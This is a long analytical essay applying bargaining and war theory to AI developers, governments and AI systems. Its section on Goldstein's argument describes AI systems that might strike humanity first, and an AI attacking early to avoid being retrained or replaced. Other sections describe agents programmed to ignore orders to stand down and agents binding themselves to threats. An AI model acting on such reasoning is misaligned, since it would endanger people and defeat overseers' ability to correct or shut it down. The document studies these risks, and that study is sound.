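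Historians disagree about how much of the decision this explains. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), put far more weight on German ambitions for expansion, which would make talk of a closing window partly an excuse. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread the responsibility across several governments, though *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites him for German strategists' interest in a preventive attack on Russia. Stephen Van Evera stressed first-strike advantage, arguing in 1984 that a widespread belief in the power of the offensive made every government afraid of mobilising late.

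Scholars don't even fully agree on which power was rising. In his study of what he calls the Thucydides Trap, Graham Allison treats Germany as the challenger and Britain as the declining power. He counts 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. That count depends on which rivalries he chose to include, and it doesn't show that the declining side attacked because it was declining.

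Senior people in Berlin certainly had a preventive motive, and wrote it down at the time. But Moltke had already told the Kaiser in December 1912 that if war was coming, the sooner the better, and Germany did not go to war then. Something else must explain why it did in 1914. The obvious candidates are the assassination in Sarajevo and the hope that Russia or Britain would stay out. So the case supports the modest claim that expecting decline made German leaders readier to accept war in a crisis.

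### Laying down arms after a civil war

Sometimes the settlement itself shifts the balance of power. A rebel army that signs a peace treaty usually has to disband and give up its weapons, while the government keeps an army and police. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), argues that this is why so few civil wars end in negotiation. She found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. The parties could often agree on terms, but they could not convincingly promise to keep them after one side had disarmed, because no neutral authority remained in the country to enforce the treaty.

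In her data, negotiations succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the parties' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed without such a guarantee. In Zimbabwe, one of the successes, guerrillas gathered at assembly points under the 1979 agreement while a Commonwealth force monitored the ceasefire. Angola's 1991 peace between the government and the rebel movement UNITA, which had only a small United Nations mission to observe it, failed. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, rejected the result of the 1992 election and went back to war with fighters he had never disbanded.

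Outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to last, in which case Walter's figures overstate the effect of a guarantee. Angola also has a possible simpler explanation, since Savimbi may never have intended to accept anything but victory. Even so, disarmament is one of the clearest historical examples of the mechanism. The shift in power is large and fast, and everyone can foresee it because it is written into the treaty. The parties can slow it by disarming in stages, but the last stage still leaves one of them exposed.

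### Preventive attacks in the laboratory

Historical cases mix several causes, but the laboratory experiments in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) separate the commitment problem from private information. The commitment problem sharply increased how often people fought. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. This doesn't show that hidden strength is harmless in general, because the shift alone may have given most players who were going to fight enough reason to do so.

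Quek supports this with a case study of Japan's decision for war in 1941, when an American embargo was running down Japanese oil reserves. The match is encouraging, but Japan is such a clear example of a country with a shrinking window for action that it is an easy test.

Abbink and colleagues built a game close to the two-day example and played it with students in Nanjing. In each of two stages, a rising player proposes how to divide 10 tokens with a declining player, who accepts or fights. Only the declining player can start a fight, so fear of being struck first can't be a reason to fight. A fight in either stage decides all 20 tokens and costs each player 5. The declining player wins with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second.

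A first-stage fight is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in that stage and, in theory, will offer nothing later, so the declining player should always attack. If the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is only 0.7, an attack is worth 9 tokens. An offer of 9 is then enough to prevent it, and there should be no attacks. The researchers ran several variations, most for 20 rounds with changing partners.

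| Version | Does theory predict an attack? | Declining players who attacked in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (first-stage chance of 0.7) | No | 41.0% |
| Rising player bound to its second offer | No | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | Yes | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | Yes | 37.4% |
| Cost of fighting raised to 9 tokens | No | 26.8% |
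| Cost of fighting lowered to 1 token | Yes | 71.8% |

The size of the shift, the ability to make binding promises and the cost of fighting all affected behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, but much less strongly. Ideas of fairness seem to explain much of the gap. Many players whose power was declining accepted ten tokens, half of the total, although an attack would have paid slightly more on average. Dislike of risk would also have led them to accept.

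They were right to be suspicious of the rising player. In the baseline version, rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of 0.47 tokens out of 10. Rising players could announce their planned offers in advance, but these announcements had no measurable effect on whether the other player attacked.

Binding promises helped less than one might expect, partly because rising players often promised too little. In 42.2 per cent of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens an attack was worth, and 59.8 per cent of declining players then attacked, compared with 31.8 per cent when the total was 11 or more. A device that makes promises credible does not ensure that they are large enough.

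Chat halved the rate of attack, although in theory it should have made no difference because nothing said in it was binding. Pairs who could talk often settled on an even split. Students who share a sense of what is fair can find such a split quickly, but two AI agents with unfamiliar goals might not. The students also risked only a few tokens and went home with about ten dollars on average, so we can learn little from their choices about how anyone would act with a country at risk.

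### When AI could create a lasting lead

Suppose B is a developer that expects to complete a system able to do most AI research by itself. Its rival, A, is ahead today but would soon fall permanently behind. B might sincerely offer to share the benefits, but once its system could defeat anything A might do, A could not make B keep the bargain. In the model, A's chance of winning tomorrow would be close to zero, and A would get only what B chose to give.

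How serious this is depends greatly on who A and B are. If they are two firms in the same country, they can sign a contract, and a court can enforce it as long as the winner remains weaker than the state. Rival governments have no such court. Neither do AI systems pursuing their own goals, unless people give them standing to sue.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this reasoning to governments competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The authors expect that a state which saw a rival close to building it would sabotage the project, because the rival might either gain overwhelming power or lose control of the system. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,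 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that fear of sabotage would discourage every state from racing for dominance.

The two sides lose less from sabotage than from war, which makes the threat easier to believe. But in Fearon's model and in the Nanjing laboratory, fighting is also more common when the sides lose less by it. The threat can keep the peace only if B can avoid an attack by holding back, so A must be able to see that B has held back. If A can't tell, B gains nothing from restraint and may as well continue in secret.

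The proposal therefore works only if governments foresee a shift in power so large that they would risk a confrontation to stop it. But the shift must also come slowly enough for them to notice the project and interrupt it in time. If the last step could take only weeks, a worried government would have to act on suspicion long before it had proof.

Critics have focused on this point. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that governments could judge a rival's progress well enough, and worry that the threat of preventive attacks would itself be destabilising. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spending on chips and data centres is a poor guide to capability, so a government relying on it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks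 and Khoja, defending deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argue that it can work without perfect knowledge, because a state planning to race ahead in secret has to allow for the risk that spies or leaks will expose it.

Their reply is reasonable but incomplete. A small chance of discovery can deter a government with a lot to lose. It does less to reassure the other government, which has to decide whether to strike when its spies have found nothing.

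*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attack meant to prevent a shift in power. The target was a single building in a known place, yet Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid drove Iraq towards a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI project whose staff and software survived an attack could respond in the same way, and software is easier to move than a reactor.

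### Goldstein's case for war between AI systems and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the most direct use of Powell's argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. The limit on power matters because a system far stronger than humanity would have no need to bargain. Goldstein argues that humanity can expect AI systems within this range to keep growing stronger, and so cannot trust them to honour today's deal.

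He gives three reasons to expect the shift, some stronger than others. The first is scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall by a predictable amount as developers add data and computing power. These laws make progress foreseeable, but the progress they describe is steady, and A and B could handle steady change with a series of payments. They also describe only how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of winning a war.

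Goldstein's second reason is that some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. He thinks such jumps may be among the most dangerous shifts, and cites a 1996 paper by Fearon which argues that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through continuous change. But he also calls the jumps unpredictable. People would attack in advance only if they thought a jump likely, so an ability that surprises everyone comes too late to prompt a preventive war.

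Some of the suddenness may also come from how researchers measure ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps become gradual improvements on measures that give credit for near misses. This may be less reassuring about conflict than it sounds, because an attempt to break into a military network either succeeds or fails.

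Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, fits the theory best. The resulting shift in power could be large and fast, and people could see it coming by watching how much AI research the systems were doing. Goldstein also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that leaders treat the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far ahead it will end up. A fast rise also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation.

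On this account, humanity is the declining side and has the motive to attack. Goldstein's paper adds that the AI systems might anticipate this and strike first. But a rising power normally gains by waiting, so the systems would need to believe both that humans were about to act and that striking first would considerably improve their own chances. An AI system might also be the declining side. If it expected its developer to retrain it or replace it with a newer model, it would have a motive to attack early, however weak its position.

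Some bargains that people and AI systems might want would themselves shift power. An AI system that accepts an off switch becomes weaker as soon as it agrees, like a rebel army that hands in its rifles, and has only a human promise to protect it afterwards. Permission to self-improve shifts power toward the AI system instead. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited amount grants a limited shift. But by the argument he takes from Fearon, a limited shift need not ruin a bargain. Small permissions, each granted in return for a concession at the time, could keep both sides content, provided that none could set off a large jump. Goldstein himself proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out recursive self-improvement. In the two-day example, a limit that kept A's chance from falling below 0.4 would prevent the attack.

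The second part of the argument is about how a war would escalate. Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without any formal agreement by stopping at conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. These lines tend to hold when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to match ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein calls the difficulty of limiting such a war a commitment problem too. But in his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and only 0.3 from breaking the limits while the other respects them. Neither would gain by breaking them, which suggests a milder problem. The two sides would need a way to recognise the same line, and enough confidence that the other recognised it too, but they would not need to bind themselves.

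## Checking for threats and rival commitments

Clifton and colleagues list another cause of conflict alongside private information and commitment problems. Two agents may each commit to a demand before knowing what the other has committed to, and the demands may be incompatible. This could lead to a fight that neither wanted, even if both agents knew each other's strength, expected it to stay the same and could keep any promise. Better ways of making commitments credible don't remove this danger and could increase it, because agents can use them to commit to threats as well as promises.

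A makes a deterrent threat when it promises harm if B does something, and a compellent threat when it promises harm unless B does something. The word "compellence" seems to come from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017). Compellent threats are generally less likely to work, partly because B has to back down where others can see it. B can obey a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and nobody can tell whether it ever meant to act. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that people tend to be more determined when defending the status quo, and that whatever B hands over may leave it weaker in the next dispute.

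### Why an agent might carry out a failed threat

Suppose A demands 5 units of computing capacity from B and threatens to wreck servers worth 10 units to B if B refuses. A would lose 2 units by attacking. Clifton uses these payoffs in a simple threat game. Once B has refused, an attack would not get A the capacity, and A would still lose the 2 units. B can work this out and would refuse, so A, expecting the refusal, never makes the threat. If the two agents are rational and meet only once, neither should carry out a threat.

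Clifton describes three ways in which this reasoning can fail. A may expect to make similar demands of many other agents, in which case the reputation it earns could be worth losing 2 units now. A may also be disposed to punish. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. People typically reject splits they find unfair, even though this costs them money. An AI system that learned from human behaviour, or from competing with other agents, might acquire the same habit. Finally, A may have bound itself in advance, by removing the option of backing down or attaching a penalty to it.

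B might give in even if it isn't certain that A would attack. If B thinks the chance of an attack is *c*, it loses 10*c* on average by refusing and 5 by giving in, so it gives in when *c* is above one half. If B would lose 100 units in an attack, a chance of just over 5 per cent would be enough to make it give in. This is why a government might take a nuclear threat seriously even if it thinks the threat is probably a bluff.

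A can also expect to gain from a threat that will probably fail. Suppose A can bind itself to attack if B refuses, and thinks B will refuse with probability *r*. A's expected gain is 5(1 − *r*) − 2*r* units, which is positive whenever *r* is below five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent. If *r* is 60 per cent, A still expects to gain 0.8 units, although it will have to carry out the threat more often than not. Each time it does, B loses 10 units and A loses 2.

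### Leaving the last chance to the other side

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares binding oneself to burning a bridge. If an enemy expects you to retreat across the bridge, it may keep advancing. Once you have burned the bridge, the enemy knows you can only fight, and it has to decide whether to go on. Schelling borrows the legal idea of the "last clear chance", which places responsibility for an accident on whoever was last able to prevent it. In a confrontation both sides want to avoid, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other with the last chance to prevent it.

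The small American garrison in West Berlin worked this way. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths could have made it impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. A vague commitment is weaker. The Western powers had clearly committed themselves to West Berlin, but not to the integrity of Berlin as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, they chose to interpret their obligations as not requiring force.

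Governments have also tried to stop themselves from changing their minds. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that Switzerland would fight if attacked and that any instruction to the contrary was enemy propaganda. The owner of an AI agent could do something similar by programming it to ignore later orders to stand down.

Such commitments normally lose credibility if made too often. Schelling points out that if Congress passed a solemn resolution about every place it wanted the Soviet Union to leave alone, the resolutions would soon mean little. The law also limits what people can bind themselves to. Clifton notes that someone making a threat can't usually ask the state to lock them up if they fail to carry it out. An AI agent that could change its own code, and prove to others that it had done so, might avoid both problems.

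A can threaten to create a risk of disaster rather than a certainty. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes Schelling's example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither could believably threaten to jump, but one could move closer to the edge, where the ground is slippery, and stay there until the other gave in. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It is easier to believe than a threat to jump because the climber doesn't have to choose death at the last moment, but sometimes both will fall.

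### The game of Chicken

When both sides can bind themselves, the situation resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table shows the payoffs in Clifton's version, with A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A holds firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A is sure that B will hold firm, A should give way, and the reverse is also true. So there are two equilibria, each with a different winner. In a third, the mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random with the same odds. If B holds firm with probability *h*, giving way is worth −*h* to A and holding firm is worth 1 − 11*h*. These are equal when *h* is 0.1, so each agent holds firm one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred. Each loses an average of 0.1.

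Now suppose there is a 0.5 probability that each agent has secretly bound itself to hold firm. An agent that hasn't done so gives way, since the other is too likely to be bound. They crash one time in four, and each loses an average of 2.5.

An agent benefits from secretly binding itself only if the other is less than 10 per cent likely to have done the same. Neither agent would have bound itself if it had known the true odds, but those odds would be easy to misjudge. How likely B is to bind itself depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B. Two new kinds of AI system would have little past behaviour to learn from, and what they had learned in minor disputes might not apply to a major one.

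Greater destructive power makes agents more careful only if they consider it before they commit themselves. If a crash meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, each agent in the mixed equilibrium would hold firm only one time in a thousand, and they would crash one time in a million. But if each had secretly bound itself with probability 0.5, they would still crash one time in four.

### Commitment races

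Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will give in to a believable threat unless giving in would invite enough further threats to make resisting better. In Chicken, an agent gets 1 if it commits first and the other learns of this in time, but −1 if the other does so first. Each agent therefore wants to commit as early as possible. It also has a reason to avoid learning what the other has done, because an agent that waits to find out will often end up giving in.

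Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see the danger may commit too hastily. They would gain collectively from more thought, but each would gain individually from committing sooner. The governments that feared mobilising too late in July 1914 were under similar pressure. An AI system might therefore make a commitment before it was wise enough to choose well, and be unable to undo it later.

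Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats against each other. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could differ because they could make lasting commitments by changing their code, and might find it easier to prove that they had done so. Some might be hard to retaliate against. They might also worry less about a reputation for giving in, partly because the threats could be more devastating and partly because they might not expect other powerful agents to be around to exploit their weakness. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to carrying out the threat.

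These are arguments rather than findings, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. Others have found it hard to dismiss. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would avoid such races. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

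### How transparency can calm or feed a race

Clifton points out that transparency could either help prevent commitments or encourage them. A country that watches a rival closely may notice that it is building a doomsday device and respond before the device is ready. But in a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

A would have little reason to make a commitment that B could never learn of, because it could not make B give way. If B learned of the commitment immediately, B would give way and they would not crash, but both agents would have a strong reason to commit first. They risk a crash when each expects the other to learn of its commitment but the news may arrive too late.

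Suppose each agent plans to bind itself at a random moment in the next ten seconds, but will hold back if it hears that the other has done so. If the news takes one second to arrive, there is a 19 per cent chance that both will bind themselves before hearing anything. If it takes a tenth of a second, the chance falls to 2 per cent. But if the faster news also leads both agents to act within one second instead of ten, the chance returns to 19 per cent. Better monitoring reduces this risk only if the delay shrinks by a larger factor than the time in which the agents act.

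It may help more to let others see an agent's plans while it is still making them, and to delay the step that makes a commitment final. For example, a firm could require its AI agent to announce any threat a day before the threat became binding. This would work only if the firm's rivals accepted a similar delay, since otherwise they could bind themselves during that day.

Clifton also suggests that A could commit to attacking only if B rejects a particular split, rather than whenever B refuses to give up the whole prize. If both agents name the same split, and it gives each more than it could expect from playing Chicken, both would prefer this commitment to the cruder one. Clifton acknowledges that the method is brittle, because it fails if the agents calculate the split differently.

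### Two ideas of a fair share

Suppose A and B must agree on how to divide 100 units of computing capacity, and neither can use any of it until they do. A can use all 100 units, but B can use no more than 50. Economists have proposed several rules for such cases. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each agent 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so A gets about 67 units and B gets about 33.

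There are respectable arguments for both rules. If A follows the second and B the first, they will demand 117 units in total. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash share, and the other defines it as asking for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war, even though neither set out to exploit the other.

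*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) argues that researchers usually test cooperative learning methods in games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. In games with several such outcomes, agents trained with these methods could fail to cooperate because they had learned different norms. Agents built to switch between norms cooperated significantly more. Some failures remained, because an agent that readily accepts the other side's norm is easy to exploit, while one that guards against exploitation will sometimes reject a sincere partner. The games were simple, so the results show how such failures can happen but not how often more capable systems would fail.

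People also tend to favour the standard of fairness that suits them. Babcock and Loewenstein, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), describe experiments in which pairs of people negotiated a settlement for a road accident. 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle when they knew which side they were on before reading the evidence, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it only afterwards. This suggests that AI developers should agree on a standard of fairness before they know which of them it will favour.

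### Pretending to be stubborn

An agent may also hold out for an unfair share to make others think it can't accept less. In Abreu and Gul's model (*Bargaining and Reputation*, 2000), each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that always insists on a fixed share. A flexible agent can gain by imitating the stubborn type, so neither side can tell which type it is facing. Both hold out until one concedes, and the delay makes the prize worth less to both.

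Suppose the stubborn types demand 60 of 100 units, and the two sides are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn. A flexible agent can get 40 units by conceding at once. In equilibrium, waiting gets it no more than this on average, because the chance of getting 60 only just makes up for the loss from delay. Two flexible agents can therefore expect about 80 units between them and lose the other 20 to delay, even if stubborn agents are very rare. If both agents are stubborn, they never reach a deal.

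The result depends on the two sides being evenly matched. If one side is less patient or less likely to be stubborn, it may concede at the start, which avoids much of the waste. For AI systems, the model suggests that a few agents with rigid demands could make bargaining more wasteful for everyone, because other agents could gain by imitating them. Imitation would be harder if agents could prove they were flexible, but a flexible agent would be reluctant to do so.

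### Cuba, October 1962

On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He demanded that it remove them and ordered the American navy to stop further weapons deliveries. He also made a deterrent threat, saying that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union."

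Schelling thought that carrying out this threat would have been irrational, and probably contrary to Kennedy's own policy of responding in proportion to an attack. But he didn't think the threat was empty, because announcing it must have somewhat raised the chance that a single nuclear explosion would start a full-scale war.

Kennedy was less definite about what he would do if the missiles already in Cuba stayed there. He said further action would be justified, but he did not name a deadline or publicly commit to an invasion. The naval blockade gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, the last clear chance to avoid a collision, because his ships could turn back without either side firing. It also gave both governments several days to negotiate.

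On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles. He also said that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey within a few months if the Soviet government kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next morning. The only American concession made public was a promise not to invade Cuba.

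The secrecy protected the credibility of Kennedy's other commitments. Schelling explains that the United States defended places like Berlin partly because giving way in one place would make its threats elsewhere less believable. A private concession gave Khrushchev a reason to back down without showing others that Kennedy had also given way. The secrecy also misled observers for years, because anyone who knew only the public terms could easily have concluded that Khrushchev gave way to firmness alone.

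It is hard to say how much the threats contributed, because Khrushchev received a threat and an offer on the same evening. The two leaders were also lucky. Earlier that day, Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. If Kennedy had bound himself to retaliate automatically for such an attack, he would have had no time to make the offer. If everyone could read an AI agent's commitments, the agent might be unable to make a private concession like Kennedy's.

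### Perimeter and automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union later automated part of the decision to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch nuclear weapons to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision in place of the people who normally would have.

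Perimeter was a defensive system, intended to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders. It is a poor example of a public commitment, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. It couldn't deter an enemy that didn't know about it, but it may have reassured Soviet leaders that they didn't need to launch their missiles at the first warning of an attack.

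Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would make an aggressive nuclear threat more effective (an early version of their work appeared as *Out of the Loop Again*, 2025). They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people would control the launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

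| Respondents | Effect of automation on the estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the threat | Effect of automation on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 percentage points lower |

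In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying Russia. Automation also raised the public's estimate of the risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points, so part of its effect may have come from fear of a malfunction. The second survey was a harder test, because its description of the automated system omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

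The politicians were less willing to defy Russia when a computer was in charge, even though they did not think Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates. But less certainty does not change the expected damage if the average estimate stays the same, so this explanation works only if the politicians dislike uncertainty itself. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that politicians may find it easier to justify backing down from something unprecedented. In addition, each politician saw both versions, which may have encouraged them to give different answers, though one might then expect their risk estimates to differ too.

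The surveys leave out the hardest step for a government making such a threat, which is proving that the system is switched on. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) explains that in practice a government would be unwilling to show anyone the code in case it revealed a weakness, and would have a reason to claim that it had a system when it didn't. The paper describes the effects in its surveys as meaningful but modest. The results are fairly good evidence that automation can make the public take a threat more seriously, but weak evidence that it would change what a government did in a real crisis.

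### Refusing to give in

If threats work because targets give in, an agent might adopt a policy of never giving in. In the threat game, B loses 5 units whenever it gives in. If A knows that B will always refuse, A expects to lose 2 units by binding itself to attack, so it leaves B alone and B avoids the 5-unit loss.

However, some agents may threaten B anyway, perhaps because they bound themselves before they learned of B's policy, don't believe that B will stick to it, want to impress other targets, or are spiteful enough to enjoy the damage. B loses 10 units each time one of them attacks. If every agent would threaten B when B gave in, refusing is better for B only if the policy deters more than half of them. If B lost 100 units in each attack, the policy would have to deter more than 95 per cent.

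The American and British governments have long refused to pay ransoms to terrorists, while several other European governments have paid. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) found that hostages from countries that refused to pay fared much worse, but found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens terrorists kidnapped. Kidnappers may take whoever is within reach, without knowing the victim's nationality or believing the government's stated policy. An AI agent that could prove its policy to everyone who might threaten it would have a better chance of deterring them.

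B must also decide what counts as a threat. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that A holds 30 of 100 units and expects a fight to be worth 50 units to itself and 25 to B. A says that it will fight unless B hands over another 20 units. A would rather fight than keep the present arrangement, even if its warning had no effect on B, so B can't deter it with a policy of refusal, though the demand may look like extortion. If B refuses, it gets 25 units from the fight instead of the 50 it could have kept.

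One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether A would still do the harm if it expected no influence on B. A would not attack the servers, because it would lose 2 units and gain nothing, but it would fight for the capacity. The answer depends on A's chances of winning and what it would lose by fighting, which B may not know. An extortionist therefore has a reason to claim that it would gain from a fight.

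Two agents that both refuse to give in may also disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over 100 units, A thinks its fair share is 67 units and B thinks its fair share is 50. Each sees its own position as self-defence and the other's as extortion, and if neither will move, they both get nothing.

Clifton and colleagues point to a more flexible policy, proposed by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for agents with different standards of fairness. B sometimes accepts an offer it considers unfair, but refuses often enough that A gains nothing by asking for more than B considers fair. When A demands 67 units, B accepts slightly less than 75 per cent of the time. On average, A then gets slightly less than the 50 units it would have got by asking for the share B considers fair. About a quarter of the time they still reach no deal, even if A sincerely considers its demand fair. But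 if A asked for 52 units, B could accept about 96 per cent of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness would rarely prevent a deal.

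## Judging whether a past conflict is a fair comparison for AI systems

A war can show that a cause of conflict is real, but that doesn't mean the same cause would operate between two AI systems. To judge whether it would, an analyst can name the one cause the war is meant to illustrate, then look for evidence that it was at work, such as letters from before the fighting. The analyst can then list the conditions that cause needed to lead to war and check whether each holds for the particular AI systems in question. The answer may differ between two firms' purchasing agents and two governments' hacking agents.

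People often compare a past conflict to AI systems without checking whether all the conditions that led to the conflict are present. For example, Japan hid its military strength before 1904 and AI developers hide some of what their systems can do, but secrecy leads to war only in combination with other conditions.

### The war of 1904 as a test

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, carry out cyberattacks for rival governments that dispute 100 units of computing capacity. B is much better at breaking into networks than A's government believes. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War, in which Japan could not prove its hidden strength, looks like a good comparison.

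There is fairly good evidence that hidden strength contributed to the war, since the two governments' estimates of the odds of winning were far apart. But Japan may also have gone to war because of an advantage from striking first, and that possibility needs a separate check.

Japan's hidden strength led to war with Russia only because three other things were true. The two sides' estimates of Japan's chance of winning differed by more than the losses war would bring them, as a share of the stakes. Japan could not prove how good its army was without fighting. And its plans would have lost much of their value if Russia had known them.

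The first condition could easily hold for A and B, since a new AI agent is as untested as the Japanese army was. If A expects to win with probability 0.8 and B expects to win with probability 0.6, they can reach a deal only if they expect fighting to cause them combined losses of at least 40 units. A cyberattack may cause much smaller losses than that.

The second condition is doubtful. B's government could let a copy of B attack a replica network that A's government had built, whereas Japan could not stage a trial war for Russian observers. If the copy broke in, A's government would have far better evidence of B's abilities than the Tsar had of Japan's.

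Whether the third condition holds depends on why B is strong. If B relies on a few undiscovered software flaws, a demonstration would reveal them and A's government could repair them, perhaps within days. If B is more skilled, it can break into the replica by a method it doesn't need for the real attack. So 1904 is a fair guide to conflicts between agents that depend on particular secrets, but a poor one when one agent is more skilled than the other.

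The check on striking first leads to a similar conclusion. B's general skill will last, but A might at any time find and repair a flaw that B could exploit, so B has a reason to attack soon. The agents most like Japan in having strength they can't reveal are therefore also like it in having a reason to hurry, and better information alone might not prevent conflict between them.

### How AI agents differ from states

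Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. A government needs years to build up an army, but a developer that obtains more chips can start thousands of new copies on the same day. Power can therefore shift faster, which makes commitment problems worse. But an agent with copies in several places is harder to destroy in a single attack, which reduces the advantage of striking first.

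Copying could also make threats more dangerous. In the earlier threat game, A demanded 5 units and lost 2 by attacking when B refused. If A's copies are making the same demand of many other targets, and one public attack persuades one more target to hand over 5 units, A and its copies gain more than the 2 units lost in the attack. The attack has this effect only if the targets realise that the copies are linked. A newly released agent that nobody can connect with any past behaviour has less reputational reason to carry out a threat. It also has no record of keeping promises, which makes commitment problems harder to solve.

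Inspection reduces the problem of private information, but it can leave the inspected side worse off. In the example where B's cost of fighting was either 5 or 35, A would offer B 35 units to be safe if it thought high costs were unlikely. If A could read B's costs, it would offer a high-cost B only 5. Developers may therefore prefer systems that rivals can't read, even if making all systems readable would reduce fighting.

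An AI system that can alter its own code could ease commitment problems by binding itself to its promises, though it could also bind itself to threats. This doesn't work if someone else can alter the system too. If its developer can retrain it overnight, for example, rivals can rely on its promises only until the next update. New governments also break their predecessors' promises, but rivals can usually see an election coming, while retraining may happen without warning.

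Hammond and colleagues warn that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. High speed mainly increases the advantage of striking first and the danger of rival commitments, because it leaves less time for news to arrive or for anyone to make the kind of private offer that helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

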